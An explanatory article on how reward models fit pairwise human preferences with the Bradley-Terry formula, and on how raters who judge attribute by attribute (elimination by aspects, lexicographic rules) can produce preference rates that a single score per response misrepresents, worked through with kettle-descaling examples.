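# Elimination by aspects and reward models: what happens when human raters compare AI responses one attribute at a time

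## How pairwise judgements become a reward score

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single numerical score. Developers fit it to human choices between pairs of responses, then use the scores to train a chatbot or to pick among its outputs. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that calculates the chance that a rater will prefer one response to another from the gap between their scores. Psychologists have long proposed that people often compare options one attribute at a time, without weighing a weakness on one against a strength on another. The best-known account is Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects (1972), in which a person picks a feature, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left. If raters judge chatbot responses this way, can one score per response still describe their choices,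 and if not, how much does that matter for the chatbot?

Suppose a rater compares two responses to a question about how to get limescale out of a kettle. Response A gives every step correctly in 120 words, but in a muddled order. Response B is a clear numbered list of 300 words, but it gives the wrong soaking time. A is more accurate and B is clearer. A is also shorter, which this rater likes. (Other raters prefer longer responses, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a longer response can look more helpful.) The rater clicks on A. The dataset records the prompt, the two responses and the click, but not the reason for it.

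### From choices to scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could work with modern neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and picked the better clip. In some domains people found this easier than scoring each clip. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT project applied the same idea to written responses. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs, so four responses yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. Other projects collect graded judgements ("much better", "slightly better"), but Lambert says in a course lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, that almost everyone reduces these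 to one chosen and one rejected response before training.

Write r(A) for the score of response A, with the prompt held fixed. The Bradley-Terry formula is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

or, turned round,

ln( P(A over B) / P(B over A) ) = r(A) − r(B).

The left side of that second line is the log-odds of preferring A. If raters choose A 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41, so A's score should be 0.41 higher than B's. An 80% preference needs a gap of 1.39. Equal scores mean that raters are equally likely to choose either response. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding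 the same constant to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3.2 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

Training works by penalty. For each pair in the dataset the loss is −ln of the probability that the network gave to the choice the rater actually made:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected).

This is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the network gives A a 60% chance. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.51; if the rater chose B, it is 0.92. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss. This shifts the gap in favour of the chosen response where the network gave that choice a low probability, and changes it little where the probability was already close to 100%. If a hundred raters judged our two kettle responses and sixty preferred A, the loss on that pair would be lowest at a gap of 0.41. The best-fitting gap therefore depends on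 how often raters prefer A, as well as on which response most of them prefer.

In practice, nobody has a hundred raters for the pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, observe that each response is typically compared with another just once. The network therefore has to infer the 60% from other pairs that look similar. This requires a network that already represents text well, so developers usually start from a finished language model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of NVIDIA reasoning models, describes a fairly typical recent reward model. It is a 72-billion-parameter language model with a single linear layer on top that turns its last internal state into a score, trained for one pass with the Bradley-Terry loss on 82,000 preference pairs.

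Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions under which choices between two fixed texts follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Each response has a single true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to it and always picks whichever response comes out higher. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve), the share of annotators who pick A is exactly the Bradley-Terry share. Sun and colleagues note that other assumptions lead to the same formula. Under this set, raters disagree only because their biases scatter around a common value, so the difference between a rater who cares about accuracy and one who cares about clarity counts only as measurement error. The formula also implies that mistakes vanish as the gap in utility grows. Real people keep making some, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

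### What the scores do next

The InstructGPT team used the scores to choose which version of a language model to carry forward, and as the reward in reinforcement learning, where training shifts the chatbot towards responses that score well. How accurate the scores need to be depends on how they are used. To pick the best of several responses to one prompt, they only need to put the responses in the right order. Sun and colleagues base their argument on this point, since the same response wins under any change to the scores that keeps their order.

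Reinforcement learning needs the gaps between scores to be accurate, as well as their order. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the standard setup, which rewards the chatbot for high scores and penalises it for drifting from the model it started as. The strength of the penalty is β. The ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1.39, the trained chatbot would produce the higher-scoring one about four times as often as the other with β at 1, and about sixteen times as often with β at 0.5. So if the reward model makes the gap too wide, the chatbot will favour the better response too strongly, even when the order is right.

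Some recent recipes drop the penalty. *Nemotron-Cascade* instead samples eight responses per prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's spread. This removes the arbitrary constant and the overall scale but keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. What the chatbot learns therefore still depends on whether the runner-up scores just below the winner or halfway down to the worst response.

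### Trading off, or refusing to

Suppose the rater would mark A at 9 out of 10 for accuracy, 4 for clarity and 7 for brevity, and B at 7, 9 and 5. The rater could decide by multiplying each mark by the importance of its attribute and adding the results. Psychologists call this the weighted additive rule, and the review *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection* lists it first among decision strategies. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, A gets 6.6 and B gets 7.4, so B's clarity makes up for its error. Such a rule is compensatory because enough strength on one attribute can outweigh weakness on another.

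Under a non-compensatory rule, a difference on one attribute can settle the choice regardless of the others. A rater who looks at accuracy first sees that A scores 9 and B scores 7, picks A, and stops. Lexicographic rules, which go through the attributes in a fixed order of importance, are non-compensatory, and so is elimination by aspects. The review *Measurements of Rationality* points out that people using a lexicographic rule compare the options on one attribute at a time and never work out an overall value for either. This matters for reward models because they have to give each response an overall value that the rater may never have formed.

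You can't tell from one click which of the two kinds of rule a rater is using. If the weights change to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the compensatory rater also picks A, by 7.8 to 7.2. Telling the rules apart requires varying the responses. If B is rewritten to earn full marks for clarity and brevity but keeps the wrong soaking time, its score rises to 7.9. The compensatory rater then switches to B, while the accuracy-first rater still picks A.

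Sometimes the instructions tell raters how to rank the attributes. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an audit in which annotators compared pairs of language model responses under a non-compensatory rule. The guidelines put correctness first and allowed length, fluency, politeness and formatting to count only when responses tied on both correctness and how they handled misleading hints in the prompt. The labels were used to check an automatic scorer, not to train a reward model. InstructGPT's priorities were looser. When criteria conflicted, helpfulness to the user took priority in training, but for the final evaluations the team asked labelers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness. Labelers could reasonably read "prioritise" as either a heavy weight or an absolute veto.

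### Two meanings of "additive"

It is tempting to conclude that reward models assume compensatory raters, since both involve adding things up. This runs together two different sums.

A score is *additive in attributes* if it is a sum of separate contributions from attributes such as accuracy, clarity and length. Early regression versions of the Bradley-Terry model worked like this. Sun and colleagues trace them to a 1973 paper by Springall, who wrote the score as a linear combination of measured features. A neural reward model's score can be almost any function of the text, so the model can learn to give credit for clarity only when the facts are right, or to mark down length only past a certain point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the score as a stand-in for whatever aspects of a response the annotators were using, without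 concluding that human values are a single quantity.

*Additive in log-odds* is a property of comparisons, and here the network gets no freedom. Bring in a third kettle response, C, a single plain sentence that recommends undiluted vinegar and forgets to mention rinsing. Since

r(A) − r(C) = [r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)],

the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and B to C 80% of the time (odds of 4), the odds of A over C have to be 6, which is a rate of about 86%. It can't be 75% or 95%. A bigger network doesn't help, because the restriction comes from giving each response one score and subtracting, and it holds however cleverly the network arrived at the scores.

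According to Pukdee and colleagues, a set of preference rates fits the Bradley-Terry form if and only if every response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds for each compared pair equal the ratio of the two numbers. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, gives an equivalent test due to the psychologist Duncan Luce, which applies when no rate is zero. For any three responses A, B and C, the product of the rates at which raters prefer A over B, B over C, and C over A must equal the product of the rates for the three opposite preferences.

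### How firmly preferences have to chain

Luce's test is strict, and data can fail it while looking perfectly sensible. Economists and psychologists therefore use a ladder of weaker conditions, the three grades of stochastic transitivity. All of them start from the same situation, in which A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, and they differ in what they then require of A against C. With the 60% and 80% from above:

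| Condition | Rule for A over C | Required rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least one half | at least 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least the smaller of the two rates | at least 0.6 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least the larger of the two rates | at least 0.8 |
| Bradley-Terry model | log-odds add up | 0.857 exactly |

(He and Natenzon work with a marginally stricter version of the moderate grade, which rules out some exact ties. No finite dataset could tell the two versions apart.)

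Bradley-Terry implies strong transitivity. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is at least as wide as either of the other two gaps, so A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. No assignment of Bradley-Terry scores can therefore reproduce data that violate strong transitivity. But data can satisfy strong transitivity without fitting Bradley-Terry. For example, a rate of exactly 0.8 for A over C would satisfy strong transitivity but differ from the Bradley-Terry value.

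### Where attribute-ordered judgement could cause trouble

A rater's choices can form a *preference cycle*. The rater might choose A over B because it is more accurate, B over C because it is clearer, and C over A because it is shorter. Raheja and Pochhi explain that cycles occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons. No scores can fit these choices, because they would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). The choices violate even weak transitivity.

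*Wrong magnitudes* are harder to notice. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 70% of the time. These preferences aren't circular, and the right order is A, B, C. But under Bradley-Terry, the first two rates imply that A should beat C 86% of the time, so the fitted scores have to overstate the preference for A over C, understate one of the others, or spread the error around. Elimination by aspects allows this pattern because, as He and Natenzon show, it guarantees only moderate transitivity. Someone who only wants the best of three responses may never notice the problem, but it could matter in reinforcement learning, where training depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

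A single score can also fail when *raters have different attribute orders*. Suppose three consistent raters compare the kettle responses. One goes by accuracy and ranks them A, B, C, another goes by clarity and ranks them B, C, A, and the third goes by brevity and ranks them C, A, B. A separate score for each rater would fit all of that rater's choices. But when the choices are pooled, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, in which the pooled preferences are circular although no individual's are. A more uneven mix of raters can remove the cycle, but a single score still gets the win rates wrong. If 60% of raters go by accuracy and 20% by each of the other attributes, A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A should then beat C 94% of the time, but it actually does so 60% of the time.

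Reward models usually learn from many raters at once. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects to the usual method because one reward function can't always summarise people whose preferences vary. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but that rate doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from stable differences in what they looked for. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence of stable differences. It analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people and found that participants differed consistently in how much weight they gave to concrete features, above all length. However, giving features different weights is a milder difference than considering them in different orders, and raters who trade every feature off against the others can also differ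 in their weights.

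## Elimination by aspects, step by step

In elimination by aspects, each aspect has a fixed weight, which determines how likely a person is to consider that aspect before the others. Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, proposed the model for choices among any number of options, so the pairwise choices that reward models learn from are its simplest case.

### The procedure

An aspect is something an option either has or lacks, so a graded attribute has to enter the model as a series of thresholds, as Batley and Daly (2006), in *On the equivalence between elimination-by-aspects and generalised extreme value models of choice*, point out. Length, for example, becomes "under 100 words", "under 200 words" and so on. Given a list of aspects, each with a positive weight, the person does the following:

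1. Set aside any aspect that all the remaining options have, or that none of them has.
2. Pick one of the other aspects at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Drop every option that lacks it.
4. Repeat until one option is left.

Suppose a rater compares three responses to the same prompt. X is accurate and cites sources, Y is accurate and has a friendly tone, and Z is brief. The rater gives accuracy a weight of 4, sources 2, tone 1.2 and brevity 5, for a total of 12.2. The rater picks brevity first with probability 5/12.2, or 41%, and Z wins. Sources come first 16% of the time and X wins; tone comes first 10% of the time and Y wins. The remaining 33% of the time, the rater starts with accuracy, which eliminates Z but leaves X and Y. The rater then picks between sources and tone, with weights of 2 and 1.2, so X wins 62.5% of these cases. Overall, X wins 37% of the time,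 Y 22% and Z 41%.

Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, write the general rule for choosing x from a set S as a recursive formula:

P(x from S) = [ Σ u(α) · P(x from S_α) ] / [ Σ u(β) ]

Here u(α) is the weight of aspect α, and S_α is the part of S that has α. The top sum covers the aspects that x has and at least one other option lacks. The bottom sum covers every aspect that some but not all of the options have. To find P(x from S_α) you apply the same formula to the smaller set, and you stop when x is alone, with probability 1. (If the remaining options have identical aspects, the person picks among them at random.)

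Leaving out the aspects that every option has does not change the result. Let c be their total weight, N the top sum and K the bottom sum. Picking a common aspect eliminates nothing and returns the person to the start, so keeping common aspects on the list would give P = (N + cP)/(K + c). This rearranges to P = N/K, whatever c is. If all three responses are polite, politeness has no effect on the choice, however much the rater cares about it.

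### Two options

With two options, the first pick settles the matter. Any aspect still on the list belongs to only one of them, so picking it eliminates the other. Write u(x∖y) for the total weight of the aspects that x has and y lacks. The recursive formula then shrinks to

P(x over y) = u(x∖y) / [ u(x∖y) + u(y∖x) ].

Frank Restle had proposed this rule for pairs about a decade before Tversky, according to the lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models*. For our three responses it gives:

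| Pair | Only the first has | Only the second has | Rate for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | sources (2) | tone (1.2) | 2/3.2 = 0.625 |
| Y over Z | accuracy and tone (5.2) | brevity (5) | 5.2/10.2 = 0.510 |
| X over Z | accuracy and sources (6) | brevity (5) | 6/11 = 0.545 |

Z was the most frequent choice from the full set, even though it loses to both X and Y in pairs. This happens because X and Y split the occasions on which accuracy comes first, much as two similar candidates split a vote. Psychologists call this the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles.

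Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, use an example from the economist Gerard Debreu. A person who slightly prefers a Beethoven symphony to a Debussy suite is offered the suite and two equally good recordings of the symphony. The Debussy gets about half the choices and each Beethoven recording about a quarter, so the Debussy is chosen more often than either recording, though it would narrowly lose to either one alone. Bradley-Terry, extended to larger sets in the usual way, can't produce this reversal, because it keeps the ratio between two options' chances of being chosen the same whatever else is on offer.

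### Why majority choices can't cycle

Let W(x) be the total weight of all the aspects of x, including those it shares with other options. If u(x∩y) is the weight of the aspects that x and y share, then

W(x) − W(y) = [ u(x∖y) + u(x∩y) ] − [ u(y∖x) + u(x∩y) ] = u(x∖y) − u(y∖x).

By the two-option formula, x wins more than half the time exactly when u(x∖y) is larger than u(y∖x). The aspects that x and y share add the same weight to both totals, so this happens exactly when W(x) is larger than W(y). In the example, the totals are 6 for X, 5.2 for Y and 5 for Z, and the majority choices follow that order.

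Elimination by aspects therefore never produces a cycle in pairwise majority choices, because total weights, like reward scores, can always be ranked from highest to lowest.

The order is also additive in aspects, since W is a sum. A compensatory rater who added up the same weights would rank the responses identically. Accuracy alone (4) weighs less than brevity (5), but accuracy and sources together (6) weigh more, so X ranks above Z because of two aspects, neither of which would be enough alone. This is slightly odd for a non-compensatory rule, because a single aspect decides each comparison between X and Z, and the rater never balances one aspect against another. The aspects offset each other only in how often each response wins over many comparisons.

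The proof concerns rates, and individual clicks can still go round in a circle. If our rater picks aspects afresh for each of the three pairs, the clicks run X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X 14.5% of the time, and the opposite way round 10% of the time. That adds up to about 25%, which is also what you would get from coin tosses. A few circular triples in a dataset with one click per pair are therefore no evidence against the model. (The two directions would be equally likely if the rates passed Luce's test for Bradley-Terry, so these rates fail it.)

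The proof also requires that the weights stay the same from pair to pair and that each aspect belong to the response itself, as "under 150 words" does. An aspect like "noticeably shorter than the other one" breaks the second condition because whether a response has it depends on the response it is paired with, so the response has no fixed total W. Rules that ignore small differences between two responses also depend on such comparisons, and they can produce cycles.

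### Utility over distance

Total weight fixes which option wins more often, but the size of the majority also depends on how much the two options overlap. He and Natenzon study a general class of models with this property, which they call moderate utility models:

P(x over y) = F( [ V(x) − V(y) ] / d(x, y) ).

V is the utility of an option, and d measures how different two options are. F turns the ratio into a probability. It rises as the ratio rises, and F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so equal utilities give a probability of 50%. The measure d must behave like a distance. It is zero only between an option and itself, it is the same in both directions, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly.

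Elimination by aspects fits this form when V(x) is the total weight W(x), d(x, y) is the total weight of the aspects that only one of x and y has, and F(t) = 1/2 + t/2. If x has aspects of weight a that y lacks, and y has aspects of weight b that x lacks, the ratio is (a − b)/(a + b). Applying F gives a/(a + b), which is the two-option formula. The distance d satisfies the triangle inequality because if only one of x and z has an aspect, y must differ from one of them on that aspect.

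He and Natenzon's theorem is that pairwise choice rates over a finite set of options have this form if and only if they satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. The "only if" half starts from a 1976 argument by the psychologist Henry Halff. Suppose x beats y and y beats z. The utility gap from x to z is the sum of the two smaller gaps, while the distance from x to z is at most the sum of the two smaller distances. The ratio for x and z therefore can't fall below both of the other ratios. In our example:

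| Pair | Gap in total weight | Distance | Gap ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| Y and Z | 0.2 | 10.2 | 0.02 |
| X and Z | 1.0 | 11 | 0.09 |

The last ratio lies between the other two, and so does the choice rate. To prove the "if" half, He and Natenzon start from any moderately transitive rates and build utilities and distances that reproduce them. They also show that without the triangle inequality, the formula fits any rates that satisfy weak transitivity. The triangle inequality therefore accounts for the whole difference between moderate and weak transitivity.

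Moderate transitivity is a fairly demanding condition. Suppose A beats B 95% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. Weak transitivity would allow A to beat C as little as 51% of the time, while moderate transitivity requires at least 95%. He and Natenzon count the ways of ranking the pairwise rates from highest to lowest. Moderate transitivity permits two thirds of the rankings that weak transitivity allows when there are three options, and fewer than one in seventeen when there are five.

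Data that pass the test still don't show that people eliminate by aspects, since the theorem covers many other models. Batley and Daly list two more properties that Tversky derived for choices from larger sets. Adding an option can never raise the chance of choosing an existing one, and the chance of choosing x from three options is at least the product of its chances against each rival separately. For X, the chance is 0.369 and the product is 0.341. But they note that these properties aren't sufficient either, and that nested logit, a standard model of utility maximisation, has all of them.

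### The bicycle and the pony

Strong stochastic transitivity is what fails. X beats Y 62.5% of the time and Y beats Z 51% of the time, so strong transitivity requires X to beat Z at least 62.5% of the time. It does so 54.5% of the time. (Bradley-Terry would require 63.4%.)

He and Natenzon trace the underlying idea to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen in 1958, and retell a version attributed to the statistician Leonard Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child immediately chooses it over the first bicycle, but still can't decide between it and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony just as readily.

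Tversky's version compares a trip to Paris, a trip to Rome, and the Paris trip with a small bonus. *Heuristic Choice Models* gives each city a weight of 1,000 and the bonus, one dollar, a weight of 1. Paris with the dollar beats plain Paris every time, because plain Paris has no aspect of its own. It beats Rome only 1,001 times in 2,001, or 50.02% of the time, because the bonus is a tiny part of the difference between Paris and Rome.

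By the same arithmetic, the choice between X and Y is relatively decisive because they share accuracy and differ only in sources and tone. If Y had a different aspect of weight 4 in place of accuracy, the totals would still be 6 and 5.2, but X would win only 6/11.2 of the time, or 54%. For a given gap in total weight, the choice is more lopsided when the two options have more in common. A lopsided vote between two near-identical drafts can therefore come from a very small difference in total weight, whereas under Bradley-Terry it can only mean a wide gap in score.

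Experiments have found this pattern repeatedly. In a 1969 experiment by Tversky and Edward Russo, described by He and Natenzon, prison inmates in Michigan were asked to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates chose it 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. In a 2012 experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, 21 Caltech students chose between lotteries. The experimenters adjusted a safer and a riskier lottery until each student was about equally likely to pick either. The students chose a third lottery, better than the safer one in every respect, over the safer one 95% of the time and over the riskier one 78%. Female túngara frogs choosing between males' calls also violate strong transitivity while satisfying the moderate version.

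This is good evidence that similarity sharpens choices, but much weaker evidence about how people choose. It's hard to see what aspects anyone would use to eliminate options when judging the area of a rectangle, and many other moderate utility models predict the same thing.

### Bradley-Terry as a special case

If no two options share an aspect, everything x has is something y lacks, and the two-option formula becomes

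P(x over y) = W(x) / [ W(x) + W(y) ].

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the score r(x) = ln W(x). Tomlinson and Benson prove the converse by giving each option a single aspect of its own with weight e^r, which reproduces any set of Bradley-Terry scores. Aspects that every option has don't break this equivalence, because they drop out. Aspects that some options share and others lack, as X and Y share accuracy, can break it, because the overlap then differs from pair to pair and one number per response can't represent it.

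*Multi-Attribute Probabilistic Choice Models* (Wickelmaier, 2009) describes two data sets that depart from the Bradley-Terry model. In a German survey, 192 people said which of two drugs was more dangerous to their health, for all 15 pairs of six substances. In the pooled answers of the 48 men aged up to 30, 20 tests of each kind of transitivity found no violations of weak transitivity, one of moderate and five of strong. Bradley-Terry fitted these answers badly. Adding one aspect shared by every substance except alcohol, and another shared by ecstasy, heroin and cocaine, improved the fit a good deal. In the second data set, 39 listeners judged how "enveloping" eight audio formats sounded. Their judgements were further from Bradley-Terry, with no violations of weak transitivity, two of moderate and 23 of strong in 56 tests of each.

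Before fitting the model, though, somebody has to decide which options share an aspect, and then work out what that aspect is. Wickelmaier labels the second drug aspect "illegal", which is puzzling because the model doesn't assign it to cannabis, which was also illegal in Germany. The grouping is easier when the experimenter builds it in. Wickelmaier's software package for fitting these models, *Elimination-by-Aspects Models*, includes a 1971 dataset in which 234 people chose which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. The nine celebrities were three politicians, three athletes and three actresses, so the natural model gives each group one shared aspect, but chatbot responses don't come in groups like these.

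### Where the randomness comes from

So far the rater has picked an aspect at random at each stage, but Tversky wrote, in a passage Kohli and Jedidi quote, that "the choice mechanism at any given moment in time is entirely deterministic". In his view, a person in a given state of mind applies aspects in a definite order, and the probabilities arise because states of mind change between occasions.

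Kohli and Jedidi prove that elimination by aspects gives the same choice probabilities as a lexicographic rule with a randomly drawn order of aspects. In the lexicographic version, each time the person chooses, every aspect gets a utility equal to the logarithm of its weight plus random noise. The noise is independent across aspects and follows an extreme value distribution, a skewed bell curve common in choice models. The person sorts the aspects from highest utility to lowest and goes down the list, eliminating options. With this noise, an aspect's chance of ranking first is its weight divided by the total weight, which is also the rule for picking an aspect in the original procedure. The harder part of the proof is showing that the probabilities still match at later stages, when the person keeps using the same list.

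The two pictures can give different results when raters rank several responses, as InstructGPT's contractors did, and developers split the ranking into pairs. A rater who keeps one order of aspects for the whole ranking produces pairs with the same win rates as separate comparisons, so X ranks above Z in 54.5% of rankings. If the rater instead picks the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two, drawing a new order of aspects before the second choice, Z gains because X and Y split the first-round choices. Z then ranks above X in 51% of rankings and above Y in 59%, so the same weights put Z first instead of last.

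A random order of aspects implies a random ranking of the options, so elimination by aspects is a random utility model: on each occasion, the person picks the top option in that occasion's ranking. Economists usually put the noise in the options' utilities instead. Nested logit groups similar options into nests and lets this noise be correlated within a nest. Kohli and Jedidi (2017), in *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models*, prove that nested logit is equivalent to elimination by aspects when the aspects form a tree, as when "accurate" branches into "with sources" and "with a friendly tone". Batley and Daly had already reached the same conclusion. They warn that when two models make the same predictions, you can't determine from choice data which process people use.

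In our example, if X and Y are in one nest and Z is in another, with utilities of ln 1.2, ln 1.04 and 0 and a nesting parameter of 0.28 (1 would mean no correlation), all three pairwise rates come out exactly as before. A rater who weighs all of each response's attributes, with correlated errors for the two accurate responses, would therefore leave the same pairwise record as a rater who eliminates by aspects. Asking for a choice from all three barely helps tell them apart, since Z would win 42% of the time with the first rater and 41% with the second.

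The rates can also describe a population. Batley and Daly credit the economist Daniel McFadden with observing that, in random utility models, one person choosing repeatedly is formally equivalent to many people choosing once. With one click per pair, you can't tell whether X's 62.5% against Y means that every rater's choices vary or that five raters in eight always put sources ahead of tone.

This is consistent with the voting paradox, in which three raters with different attribute orders produced a cycle. In that example, A was first on accuracy, second on brevity and last on clarity, while B was first on clarity, second on accuracy and last on brevity. Elimination by aspects needs yes-or-no features, so suppose each attribute has a low bar and a high bar, and all six bars have equal weight. A response that is first on an attribute clears both bars, and one that is second clears only the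 low one. A then has two aspects that B lacks, and B has two that A lacks, so each is chosen 50% of the time. The same holds for the other pairs, so there is no cycle. The original three raters don't fit the model because an accuracy-first rater puts both accuracy bars ahead of everything else, whereas Kohli and Jedidi's noise moves each aspect up or down independently.

A population fits the model only if one set of weights describes everyone in it. In the drug survey, younger and older men differed significantly in how dangerous they judged the substances. Suppose response A is only accurate, B only clear and C only brief, and raters fall into three equal groups. The first group gives accuracy, clarity and brevity weights of 100, 10 and 1, the second gives them 1, 100 and 10, and the third gives them 10, 1 and 100. Each group follows Bradley-Terry perfectly, but in the pooled data A beats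 B, B beats C and C beats A, each 61% of the time.

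## Fixed attribute orders, with and without thresholds

In elimination by aspects, the order in which a rater considers the aspects changes from one choice to the next. Under the strict lexicographic rule, the order is fixed. For example, a rater might always check accuracy, then clarity, then brevity. If one response is more accurate, it wins. The rater considers clarity only if the two responses tie exactly on accuracy, and brevity only if they also tie on clarity. The rule is named after the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second, and so on.

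The preferences of a rater who follows this rule never form a cycle. Mandler (2020) proves this for any ordered list of criteria in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*. If the rater prefers A to B and B to C, there must be a first attribute in the list on which the three responses aren't all equal. On that attribute, A must be at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, or the rater would have chosen differently. At least one of those comparisons isn't a tie, so A is better than C on that attribute. The three responses tie on every earlier attribute, so the rater prefers A to C.

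### Weights that reproduce the strict rule

Suppose accuracy, clarity and brevity are yes-or-no attributes with weights of 4, 2 and 1, and a response's score is the sum of the weights of the attributes it has. A response that is accurate but neither clear nor brief scores 4. One that is clear and brief but inaccurate scores 3, so it loses, as it would under the lexicographic rule. Ranking the eight possible combinations by score, from 7 down to 0, gives exactly the lexicographic order.

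If each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it, later attributes can never overturn an earlier one. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, calls such weights non-compensatory.

If attributes have more than two levels, the weights have to be further apart. For three attributes scored from 0 to 4, weights of 25, 5 and 1 work. A one-point lead in accuracy adds 25, while the largest possible lead in both clarity and brevity adds only 4 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 24. For marks from 0 to 9, the weights would be 100, 10 and 1, and the total would be the three marks written side by side. The kettle response with marks of 9, 4 and 7 would score 947, and the one with marks of 7, 9 and 5 would score 795.

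Jedidi and Kohli (2008) state in *Inferring latent class lexicographic rules from choice data* that a linear model with suitable constraints on its weights can represent lexicographic preferences over discrete attributes. A weighted sum of attributes can therefore reproduce non-compensatory choices, even though the rater never adds anything up. A reward model needs no special mechanism to put responses in lexicographic order.

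The economics paper *A million answers to twenty questions*, by Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti, similarly shows that choosing by a checklist of desirable properties is nearly equivalent to maximising a utility function. Each yes-or-no property added to the checklist doubles the number of ranks it can distinguish, so twenty properties can sort options into 2²⁰ ranks, just over a million.

Even when the weights are compensatory, linear and lexicographic rules often pick the same option. Şimşek fitted linear rules to 51 real datasets, from medicine, sport, ecology and other fields, to predict which of two objects had the higher value on some outcome. When the attributes were reduced to yes-or-no form, only 17% of the fitted rules, on average across datasets, had non-compensatory weights. But in the median dataset, a lexicographic rule that took the attributes in order of weight agreed with the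 linear rule on 96% of pairs. With the original numerical attributes, it agreed on 85%.

This is partly because many pairs involve no conflict between attributes. In about half the yes-or-no pairs and a quarter of the numerical ones, one object was at least as good as the other on every attribute, or the two were equivalent. Şimşek's rules predict outcomes, not tastes, so these percentages may not hold for raters. Still, if accurate responses also tend to be clear, most comparisons will provide little evidence of which rule a rater is using.

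Choice rates are harder to reproduce than the order. A strict lexicographic rater who makes no mistakes picks the same response every time, but Bradley-Terry can only approach a rate of 100% by widening the gap in scores. Now suppose the rater clicks on the wrong response 5% of the time, whatever the pair. If the order is A, B, C, then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 95% of the time. These rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but they don't fit Bradley-Terry, which multiplies the odds (19 × 19 = 361) and so requires A to beat C 99.7% of the time.

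*Take-the-best*, a related rule from psychology, is for questions with a right answer, such as which of two cities is larger. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes it as consulting cues one at a time, in order of validity, and stopping at the first cue that distinguishes the options. A cue's validity is how reliably it points to the right option, so the order depends on the facts, whereas a lexicographic rater's order can be a matter of taste. A rater who can't check the responses' claims might use take-the-best to guess which response is more accurate, looking first for sources and then for specific figures. With yes-or-no cues, the 4, 2, 1 construction reproduces these choices too.

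### Debreu's non-representation result

No utility function can represent the strict lexicographic rule when attributes vary continuously. Economics textbooks often use the rule as an example of a preference with no utility function, which seems to contradict the preceding discussion if that condition is overlooked. Mandler credits the result to a 1954 demonstration by Gerard Debreu, and Lahiri (2025), in *Lexicographic Preferences over Random Availability Functions*, still cites it as well known.

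In the lecture slides *Utility Maximization 2*, Dean gives a proof that needs only two levels of the less important attribute. Let accuracy be any real number and clarity be either 1 or 2, and suppose some score u matches the rater's preferences.

1. At any accuracy level a, the clearer response scores higher, so there is an interval on the number line between u(a, 1) and u(a, 2).
2. At any higher accuracy level b, even the less clear response beats the clearer response at a. The interval for b therefore lies entirely above the interval for a, and no two intervals overlap.
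3. Every interval contains at least one rational number (a fraction), so each accuracy level gets a rational number of its own.
4. Mathematicians can put the rational numbers in a numbered list, but not the real numbers, of which there are too many. There aren't enough rational numbers to go round, so the score u can't exist.

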